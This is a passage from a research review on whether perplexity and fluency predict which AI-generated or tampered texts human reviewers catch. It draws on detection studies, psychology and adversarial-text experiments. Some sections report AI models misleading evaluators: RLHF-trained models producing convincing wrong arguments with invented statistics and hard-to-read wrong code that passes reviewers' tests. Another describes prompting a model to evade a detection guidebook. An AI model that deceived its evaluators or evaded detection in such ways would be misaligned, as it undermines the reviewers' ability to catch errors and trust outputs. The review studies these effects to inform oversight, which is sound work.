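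Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found the opposite failure in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each one from its title and subtitle. Freelance annotators, who received no training or feedback, labelled the articles in five batches of 60, half human and half machine, and explained each decision.

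Nine people judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. Four of them either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. The other five used them often for work such as editing and copywriting.

| Annotators | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 |
| Five experts | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 |

The d′ values are calculated here from the average rates. Using the false-alarm rates given elsewhere in the paper, 52.5% and 3.3%, changes d′ by no more than 0.1. The non-experts were practically guessing, though their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39. No metric could predict both groups' results well, because the experts caught nearly every machine article and the non-experts did little better than chance.

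The five experts then judged the other four batches. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. The next table compares the majority's hit rate with those of three automatic detectors. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rely on language models' word probabilities, while Pangram is a commercial classifier trained on examples.

| Machine text | Expert majority | Pangram | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
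|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 100% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 100% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 100% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% |

None of the four had a false-alarm rate above 6.7% in any batch, so the experts didn't catch more machine articles just by flagging more articles overall. On plain GPT-4o text, the experts and the probability-based metrics gave the same answers. Their answers diverged as the text became harder to detect, and in the last batch Binoculars caught 2 of the 30 machine articles while the experts caught all 30.

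To produce that last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write articles that would evade a detector following the guidebook. Although the instructions targeted the experts' clues, the articles fooled the probability-based detectors and not the experts. Presumably o1-pro chose less predictable words but kept other habits that the experts could recognise. One annotator, for example, had noticed the names that models favour. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Neither name is odd in a single article, and a perplexity score for that article doesn't measure how often the same names appear in others.

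The majority vote makes the experts look more dependable than they were individually. One expert caught only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those the model was prompted to make sound human, apparently because that expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The five experts' average hit rate in the last batch was 74%, which is a better guide than the majority vote's 100% to what a lone editor with similar experience would catch. The sample was also small and deliberately chosen. After one of the first five annotators did almost perfectly, the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the study shows that some people can detect AI text but not how common that ability is.

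### Later studies of readers

Later research supports the distinction between kinds of reader but also complicates it. Using language models often for writing differs from seeing a lot of AI text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a study by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was the only trait or habit tested that was strongly associated with how well people told AI text from human text. Smartphone and social media use did not predict success. The paper's own study included 19 native speakers who work on language models, from master's graduates to postdoctoral researchers, to estimate the upper limit of human ability.

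In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 ordinary readers made 2,318 judgements of news items and rated machine and human text as almost equally likely to have been written by a human. The average rating for each of six models, from GPT-4o down to models with 7 billion parameters, was close to the midpoint of the scale, with no significant difference between models. A metric that ranked those models by fluency would therefore have had no reliable human ranking to match.

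However, this is weak evidence about human ability. About 98% of the items came from machines, so the comparison with human text rests on perhaps 50 judgements. Loth and colleagues designed the study mainly to compare models with each other, and the newest model was GPT-4o.

*TURING* (2026) tests more directly whether measurable features of a text explain how people judge it. After statistical correction, the texts' linguistic features had no robust effect on annotators' judgements. When annotators chose descriptions to justify their decisions, though, they tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with AI. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same kind of material, clearly above the annotators, so the detectors used signals in the texts that people mostly didn't.

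### Detectability and quality

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested classifiers that are much closer to a fluency metric. The classifiers use only the average log-probability of the words (the negative of log-perplexity) and the variety of word sequences. They separated human from machine text with an average AUROC of about 0.97.

They then compared 300 human quality ratings from earlier research, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the estimated probability that a machine had written each text. The correlation was 0.097 (p = 0.092). The 95% interval, calculated for this report, runs from about −0.02 to 0.21, which rules out a strong relationship for these texts. Beam search, a decoding strategy that looks for highly probable sequences, produced the easiest text to detect and received the lowest average rating, 2.00. Contrastive search, which penalises repetition, could produce text that the classifier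 barely distinguished from human writing (AUROC 0.53 in the extreme case), but its average rating was only 2.30, against 3.26 for human text.

The relationship is weak partly because the classifier can give both dull, repetitive text and incoherent text, the two sides of the likelihood trap, a high probability of being machine-written. A text can also match human writing statistically and still make no sense.

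These ratings measure quality, though, and a reader can think a text is well written while being certain that a chatbot wrote it. The finding is a reason not to use detector scores to measure quality, but it is only indirect evidence about what reviewers would catch.

### What a defender of fluency metrics can reply

A researcher who uses perplexity as a proxy could accept nearly all of this evidence and still object that most of these studies concern authorship rather than deception. Ippolito's students and Russell's experts were deciding who wrote a text, not looking for a false claim or an altered sentence. The case for fluency metrics is stronger for tampering, but some evidence contradicts it there too. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter and 16 annotators on the same kinds of altered chatbot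 response. The annotators nearly always flagged several kinds that mostly passed the filter, although both caught one kind.

The defender can also object that these are mostly tests of detectors, and that detectors differ greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four models of the time. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of machine passages for any combination of genre and model. An older open-source classifier, trained on GPT-2's output, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. The disagreement between Binoculars and Russell's experts is therefore weak evidence about Pangram, which mostly agreed with the experts. It is also weak evidence about raw perplexity, which Binoculars uses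 only as part of a ratio.

Even so, these results don't show that perplexity reliably identifies AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had written more than three-quarters of the text. Raw perplexity scores for human and machine texts also overlap heavily. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured an average GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine texts (standard deviation 12.2) and 40.0 for human texts (standard deviation 19.3). The trained detector in the same paper wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts.

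A better detector won't necessarily be a better proxy either. The strongest general-purpose models can now detect AI text when simply asked to. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each catch 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flag at most 0.01% of human-written English texts. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs.) Gemini also gives reasons, which match the traits that earlier research found in AI writing. In Russell's earlier tests, GPT-4o caught only 3.3% of the articles written with instructions to sound human, even with the experts' guidebook in its prompt.

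A detector that gives the correct verdict on every machine text gives the same verdict on all of them, so we can't use its verdicts to predict which ones people will miss. This also follows from the correlation formula. As the metric's correlation with the truth approaches 1, its correlation with the readers' verdicts approaches 0.5, which is the readers' correlation with the truth, regardless of which texts the readers misjudge.

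The most serious objection is that these studies mostly compare whole conditions, such as decoding strategies or batches of articles, so people and metrics could rank the conditions differently and still agree about the individual texts within each one. Figures from Ippolito and colleagues allow a rough check. Two randomly chosen students gave the same answer on 59% of excerpts, while students and classifiers agreed on 61% to 70%, depending on the classifier.

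These figures need a baseline, because two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The students' overall accuracy was 71.4%. Two such students would both be right 51% of the time and both be wrong 8% of the time, giving 59% agreement, which is what the researchers observed. The same calculation for a student and a classifier gives between 62% and 66%, close to the observed range. (The differences between decoding strategies would raise the expected agreement between students by only about a point.)

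So the students' mistakes were hardly related to the classifiers' mistakes, but also hardly related to other students' mistakes. This is a rough calculation from averages, for one old model and readers of moderate skill. If it holds more widely, chance mostly determines which machine texts get past a single reader of this kind, and no metric could predict them well.

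## The case that fluency has no bearing on whether content is true

Most of the evidence so far concerns who wrote a text. But a fabricated result misleads people whoever wrote it, and a false sentence can read just as smoothly as a true one. On this view, fluency is the wrong thing to measure when looking for deceptive content, and improving the metric won't help.

The argument combines two claims, that fluency doesn't distinguish true content from false and that it doesn't predict which false claims reviewers will catch. The second doesn't follow from the first. If readers trust whatever is easy to read, they will miss fluent falsehoods more often, even if fluent sentences are no more likely to be false than clumsy ones.

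### A typo and a reversed meaning

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give a simple example. They study small alterations that make a language model misclassify a text, and they used GPT-2 to score three sentences:

| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

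The typo multiplies the perplexity by 7.6, while reversing the meaning multiplies it by only 1.7. Anyone deciding whether to see the film would care far more about the reversal. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore warn against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice an alteration. Methods that swap whole words tend to get better perplexity scores than methods that change single characters, although a swapped word is more likely to change the meaning.

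"Bad" presumably scores higher than "good" because GPT-2's training data contained more praise than criticism after similar words. That pattern doesn't depend on the quality of this particular film, so if the film is bad, the true sentence has the higher perplexity. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) states that surprisal measures the probability of tokens in context "and nothing more".

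The example is weaker evidence against perplexity as a measure of what readers notice. A reader checking for tampering would probably spot "goodd" first, which matches the scores. The sentences are also only four words long, and Wang and colleagues found that scores for such short texts are high and unstable. Either change would move the average much less in a full-length review.

### A confident model can be wrong at low perplexity

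*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result than its title suggests. The theorem concerns a copying task, in which a language model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must then output the same string, and "right" means an exact copy.

The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for chatbots, if their method of representing each token's position meets a technical condition. Most common methods do. The model must always output the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and it can't assign any bit a probability of zero. There must also be an infinite string for which the model copies every opening segment correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

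The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two long inputs of equal length differ in a small enough share of their symbols and end with the same symbol, the model's output probabilities for them are almost identical. So take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. The change barely affects the model's probabilities, so the model outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The correct answer now contains one very surprising bit, but perplexity averages that surprise over the whole string. For any small number ε, every sufficiently long length has a string that the model copies wrongly even though

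log-perplexity < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model predicts every bit in the original string with certainty (γ = 0), the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches 0, the score for a perfect prediction.

For example, suppose a model gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99 and the one flipped bit a probability of 0.01. The flipped bit raises the perplexity of a 10-bit string from 1.01 to 1.60, but raises that of a 1,000-bit string only from 1.010 to 1.015.

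Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using strings of zeros and the same strings with a final 1. As the strings grew, the perplexities of the two versions converged and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes ended the line early.

They also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with constant confidence c and is right a share a of the time, then

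log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is 99% confident and right 88% of the time has a higher perplexity, 1.75, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. It would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's perplexity.

To see how often this happens, they trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and scored it at many points during training. On strings as long as those used in training, accuracy and log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity predicted correctness very well. On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

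None of this proves that false prose has low perplexity. The theorem is about the perplexity of the correct answer, measured with the same model that attempts the task. Researchers who study deception instead score a finished text, often with a different model. The theorem's task is copying, which has one right answer, while most writing tasks have many. The theorem shows that misleading strings exist, but not that they are common.

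The effect of averaging does carry over to prose. Like the single swapped word in a 400-word text, an invented dosage would hardly change the perplexity of a whole paper, even if the scoring model gave it a low probability. Checking only the least probable tokens would avoid this dilution, but it would also flag unusual names and typos.

### Style shows who wrote a news story, not whether it is true

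Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) directly compared the two kinds of detection in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They tested stylometry, the analysis of writing style, using a classifier built on Grover, a language model trained on news. They retrained the classifier for each task, so it could have learned any stylistic differences that existed.

In the first experiment, the researchers used Grover to answer questions about CNN articles. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. They imagined a responsible user who keeps only the true answers and a malicious user who keeps only the false ones. In the second, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding them in others. They added negations where GPT-2 gave them the highest probability, effectively using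 a fluency measure to hide false statements.

| What the classifier had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles from machine articles | 94% |
| Human articles from ones with a single machine-written sentence added | 95% |
| Human answers from machine answers | 83% |
| True machine answers from false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from ones with ten altered negations | 65% |
| Original articles from ones with two altered negations | 53% |

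The classifier could detect one machine-written sentence in a long article, but it was close to guessing when two statements had been reversed. Even the 71% accuracy is inflated by differences in answer length. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers were longer on average, and a simple classifier that used only length scored 56%. On short false answers, the main classifier's accuracy fell to 62%.

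Style is a poor guide to truth in this experiment because the same model wrote the true and false answers in the same way, and the imagined users sorted them only afterwards. Stylometry has had some success in detecting human deception because people often write differently when they lie. A language model's writing doesn't show this difference, at least in this setup.

Schuster and colleagues also tested people on about 100 examples from each experiment. One volunteer, who saw only the text, did about as well as the classifier at picking out false answers (an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. Some of that gap may reflect individual ability, since there was one person in each condition, but access to other sources is the obvious explanation.

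People did much better than the classifier on the articles with two altered negations. They caught 59% of the altered articles and wrongly flagged 9% of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. In 40% of the cases they missed, the added negation hadn't changed the meaning, so their hit rate on articles that were false was probably closer to 70%. The researchers had highlighted the negations for them, help that a real reviewer wouldn't have. Still, people can catch false content that style doesn't reveal, presumably by checking it against what they know and the rest of the article.

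Later work has found stylistic differences between reliable and unreliable news, but they depend on the subject. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) found that credible entertainment news relied less on context than deceptive entertainment news, but found no such pattern in economic news. A rule learned from one kind of news could therefore fail on another. Perplexity also varies between collections of genuine news. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 1.16 for generated headlines, and 1.22 and 1.57 for two sets of real ones. The difference between the two real sets (0.35) is much larger than the difference between the generated headlines and the nearer real set (0.06).

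*The Language of Non Replicable Research* cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that studies that fail to replicate use more rare word combinations than studies that succeed. This counts against the strongest version of this view, that fluency and truth are completely unrelated. But a tendency across many papers is little help in judging any one of them, and most authors whose findings fail to replicate weren't trying to deceive anyone.

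### Perplexity with evidence

Perplexity is a better indicator of whether a claim is true when the model also has relevant evidence. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) describes a system that gives a language model evidence about COVID-19 before scoring a claim. If a trial registry lists 240 patients and a paper reports 420, a model given the registry entry should assign "420" a low probability. Without the entry, the model has little basis for rating either number as more likely.

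A model's training data can also serve as evidence. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021) compares the perplexity that models trained on Wikipedia assign to claims Wikipedia could confirm or refute. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" scored 96.74, and "All dogs speak English fluently" scored 328.23. This comparison favors the method, because the sentences differ in subject and vocabulary as well as truth. A fairer test would compare true and false versions of the same claim. Reviewers would also recognize the claim about dogs as false without a metric.

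These systems check facts by using perplexity to compare a claim with supplied evidence. Their results depend on that evidence being right, and the same false claim could score well after a misleading source. Researchers who report plain perplexity have usually supplied no evidence. The model may still score famous falsehoods poorly, but its training data contains no records of a newly invented experiment.

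### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people catch false content in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human preferences described earlier in which a reward model imitates people's ratings, makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

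The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. The question-answering experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

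| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The last column is 100% minus the rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three settings, but correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

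The evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators also got worse (71%, 76% and 90% in the three settings), so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

Wen and colleagues' explanations have little to do with smooth prose. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves, for example by starting with answer A and then defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more convincing invented statistics. The wrong programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so the students had to rely on their own simple tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, against 58.3% for the earlier version,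 yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. The faults became harder to catch as the programs became harder to read, which is the opposite of what the fluency argument would predict.

Two later papers build on the idea. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) treats the result as an example of a reward that measures the wrong thing. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make models more likely to agree uncritically with users.

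Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a more critical follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the story and could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, reward and accuracy rose together.

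They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. Their results also don't show that the missing text caused the original effect, because when they shortened the stories again in their new setup, accuracy dropped but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a person with no time to check it.

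The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead, but it does less to weaken the evidence about reviewers. People caught fewer of the errors in the second set of outputs, regardless of how those outputs were produced, and they worked under time limits similar to those many real reviewers face.

### Easily read claims seem truer

The best objection to this view comes from psychology. People are more likely to believe a statement they have already heard, whether or not it is true. Psychologists usually explain this illusory truth effect by processing fluency, which is how easily someone takes in information. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth.

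Repeating a statement moderately raises how true people rate it. *Truth from familiar turns of phrase* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2020) cites a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues that puts the average increase at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). If ratings follow a normal curve, about 69% of repeated statements get a higher rating than the average new one.

An effect of that size could substantially change the share of false texts a reviewer catches, even if fluency were unrelated to truth. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of false texts and wrongly flags 16% of honest ones, a d′ of 1. If easier reading lowers their suspicion of the false texts by 0.49 standard deviations, they catch only 31%. If it lowers their suspicion of honest texts by the same amount, false alarms also fall, to about 7%, and d′ stays at 1.

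However, most of this research doesn't vary anything that perplexity measures. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but its perplexity stays the same under the same model and in the same context. Clearer print also makes claims seem truer without changing the words. Familiarity can even make people more willing to accept the opposite of what they read. In one study that Zhang and Schwarz describe, reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open made people more willing to accept later that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed.

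No published study appears to have measured both the perplexity of a set of claims and people's belief in them. Zhang and Schwarz come closest. In about 6 billion words of online news, they found that phrases such as "more than" tend to precede larger numbers than phrases such as "less than" do. They then briefly showed students one of these phrases, followed by a percentage to classify as large or small. The students were faster (d = 0.20) and more accurate when the combination was common.

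Next they tested belief, using trivia such as the claim that gases make up more than 80% of the solar system's mass. The number in each claim was the median guess from an earlier group, so about half of people should think the true figure is higher and half lower. But the 329 participants were more likely to accept claims that used the common combinations. This also happened in a later experiment, where participants knew that the number was chosen arbitrarily, based on their postcode.

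The frequency of word combinations is closely related to perplexity, and Michaelov and Levy found that similar counts predict reading time well. So wording to which a language model assigns high probability may make a claim slightly more believable. But the claims tested were short trivia statements built from a few stock phrases, and participants had no particular reason to suspect them.

The choice of scoring model is also a problem. Cotterell (2026) argues in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that for almost any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model has surprisals that are linearly related to it. A researcher who tries several models and reports the one that best matches readers' difficulty therefore shows very little. Cotterell proposes choosing the model on independent grounds, such as the limits of human memory.

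Reviewers may also be less susceptible to fluency than ordinary readers, because their job is to question what they read. *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) describes three experiments on a similar idea, using largely unfamiliar facts. Repetition had a smaller effect on what people believed when they first saw the information as questions instead of statements, but the effect did not disappear.

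## Which features of a text make readers suspicious

The claim that fluent text is harder to catch assumes that odd wording makes readers suspicious. The rival claim, that people and metrics detect different texts, implies that readers react mostly to other things, such as tone or subject matter. Testing these claims requires evidence on which features of a text raise suspicion and which actually indicate deception.

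### Brunswik's lens model

In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a person judges something they can't observe, such as who wrote a text, from cues they can observe, such as unusual words. A cue's validity is how strongly it is linked to the truth, and its use is how strongly it is linked to people's judgements. People are accurate to the extent that validity and use match. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that poor judgement can mean that there are no valid cues, or that people ignore the valid ones or use them wrongly.

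For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, the only cue is whether a text contains rare words. Rare words appear in 70 of the human texts and 30 of the machine texts. Readers wrongly believe that rare words are a sign of a machine, so they flag 80% of the texts that have them and 20% of the texts that don't.

hit rate = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

false-alarm rate = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

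These readers are right only 38% of the time, with a d′ of −0.61. If they used the same cue in the other direction, they would be right 62% of the time. In terms of correlations, the cue has a validity of −0.4 and a use of 0.6. When there is only one cue, multiplying the two gives the correlation between the judgements and the truth:

−0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24

A program that counted rare words would predict the readers' verdict on 80% of the texts, even though the readers are right less often than if they had guessed at random.

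Suppose the readers also react to a second, unrelated cue, with a validity of 0.4 and a use of 0.6. The products are −0.24 and 0.24, so they cancel out and accuracy is exactly at chance. Both cues still strongly affect which texts the readers flag, so accuracy at chance doesn't mean that people are judging at random.

A d′ clearly below zero means that readers found human texts more machine-like than machine texts. Laubrock points out that a general reluctance to say "AI" can't explain this, because it affects all texts alike. Laubrock also found that some language models ranked texts in the wrong order when asked who wrote them, although simple classifiers could identify the source from the models' internal activity. Researchers can't inspect human readers in this way, so they have to infer which cues people use from their judgements.

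### Misleading cues in online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured both which cues readers use and whether those cues are valid. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged 7,600 short self-descriptions. Some were real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. The rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such profiles.

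In the three main experiments, where half of the texts came from machines, people were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy in the dating experiment nor feedback after each answer in the freelance experiment made a difference.

The readers still agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, significantly above the chance value of 0). They were barely more accurate than chance, so correct detection couldn't explain this agreement. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that the readers shared mistaken ideas about how AI writes.

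To find those ideas, the researchers measured about 180 features of each text. Software measured most of them, but 1,300 other workers judged whether each text seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. After narrowing the features down to 15, they fitted two statistical models, one to predict whether readers thought a machine had written the text and one to predict whether a machine actually had.

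| Feature | Change in odds that readers say "AI" | Change in odds that it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetitive content | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Grammar faults | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Family words | −9.0% | +1.4% (not significant) |

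Readers interpreted the first two cues correctly, although they gave repetition far too little weight. They misread the next four. Rare word pairs and grammar faults, for instance, were signs of a human author, but readers took them as signs of AI. The last two cues affected readers' judgments but had no significant link to authorship.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but rare word pairs generally raise it, so their results are relevant to the two opposite ways in which researchers interpret a low score. Both interpretations could be right. Texts with fewer rare pairs were more likely to come from a machine, and readers were slightly less likely to suspect them, which gives some support to the view that fluent text is harder to catch.

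In simple correlations, texts with a larger share of rare word pairs were less often machine-written (−0.21) but aroused slightly more suspicion (0.08). Texts that were easier to read, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease, were more often machine-written (0.13) but aroused less suspicion (−0.12). This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that the texts their annotators labelled "machine" were harder to read on the same formula. Texts with more first-person words, such as "I" and "me", also aroused less suspicion (−0.21), though these words were almost unrelated to authorship (0.03). For these texts, a count of first-person words would have been a better proxy for suspicion than readability or rare word pairs.

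People's explanations also covered much more than fluency. About 40% concerned content, such as whether the writer mentioned family or life experiences, while 28% concerned grammar and 24% concerned tone. People disagreed about grammar errors, taking them as a sign of AI in 7% of explanations and as a sign of a human in 5%.

Nonsense and repetition were better cues than the ones people used. A rule that labelled a text as AI whenever at least one in three of the other workers found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged authorship directly.

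### Predicting suspicion when accuracy is at chance

Jakesch and colleagues then trained models to predict how readers would judge new texts. A model based on the selected features predicted 57.6% of the judgements correctly, and a version of GPT-2 given only the text predicted 58.1%. Both results seem poor, since always predicting "human" would have been right about 53.8% of the time.

But readers agreed so little that no model could have predicted their verdicts from the text much better. A kappa of 0.07 implies that the share of readers who suspect a text varies between texts with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If those shares follow a normal curve, a program given the exact share for every text would predict only about 61% of individual verdicts correctly. The 13-point and 61% figures are this report's rough estimates from the published averages. By these estimates,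 the trained models achieved more than half of the possible improvement over always predicting "human".

Selecting texts with a weak predictor of individual verdicts can still greatly change how often people catch them. In three further experiments, the researchers generated many machine profiles and chose from the fifth that their models rated most human. New readers judged these texts human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary machine texts and 51.7% for real profiles. In the freelance experiment, readers judged the selected texts human 71% of the time.

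The hit rate fell from 48.4% to 34.3%, while the false-alarm rate was 48.3%. That lowers d′ from roughly zero to −0.36, so readers found the selected machine texts more human than texts written by people. The effect is larger than one might expect from the 58% accuracy because the researchers picked texts from one extreme and averaged over many readers, which evens out much of the individual disagreement.

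An automatic score can predict suspicion even when readers can't tell human from machine text. But the scores in Jakesch and colleagues' study came from models trained on readers' own judgements, and the study gives little reason to expect perplexity to predict suspicion as well. The texts were also only 30 to 90 words long and came from models older than ChatGPT. Jakesch and colleagues warn that both AI writing and people's ideas about it may change.

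### Unclear meaning and altered words

Readers do much better at spotting clumsy tampering. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used nine programs to alter online reviews of up to 50 words. Each program replaced words until a language model misjudged whether the review was positive or negative. Each of 378 adults then judged five altered reviews and five originals, one at a time. They labeled 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals as computer-altered, which gives a d′ of about 1.05.

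Participants also rated how clear the meaning of each review was, from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear). The altered reviews averaged 2.60 and the originals 3.44, so poor clarity was a valid cue. People also used it in the right direction:

| Clarity of altered review | Share suspected |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8% |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7% |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7% |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5% |

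At the highest rating, people suspected altered reviews only slightly more often than they suspected originals overall. Across nine programs, people also suspected a program's output less often the clearer it was on average (correlation −0.79, calculated here). Suspicion rates ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%.

Some of the better evidence that smooth text makes tampering harder to notice comes from human ratings of clarity rather than automatic scores. The same person rated a review's clarity and decided whether a computer had altered it. Someone who already suspected a review might have rated it less clear for that reason, which would exaggerate the link.

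People also noticed specific words. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants how many words in a review had changed, the participants picked out 52.4% of the altered words. Random guessing would have found about a quarter, judging by the proportion of words altered in the reviews they saw. The altered words may well have high surprisal, but the researchers didn't measure it, so we can't tell from the study whether perplexity would have predicted which reviews people suspected.

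The widely used grammar checker LanguageTool was a poor substitute for readers. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people who saw altered reviews beside the originals said that 40.6% had gained errors. The gap in added errors may be even larger, because the checker's figure could include mistakes that were already in the originals. Some readers may have called an odd word a grammar error when it broke none of the checker's rules.

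### Did grammar faults raise suspicion?

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have misread their own table when they concluded that grammar faults didn't make people more suspicious. The table groups altered reviews by participants' answers to a grammar question. People suspected 44.6% of the reviews in the "yes" group, 73.0% in the "no" group and 63.6% in the "not sure" group. The researchers take "yes" to mean that the review contained errors, which would mean faulty grammar made a review less suspicious.

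The question in the published questionnaire, however, is "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the table records answers to that question, "yes" means the grammar was good, and the result reverses. In that case, participants suspected 73.0% of the reviews they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical.

Two other results suggest that the answers were reversed. Under the researchers' interpretation, the programs whose output seemed to contain the most errors also seemed to add the fewest, with a correlation of −0.91 across the nine programs (calculated here). That interpretation also implies that people reported fewer errors as programs changed more words, while LanguageTool found more. Neither result is odd if "yes" meant good grammar.

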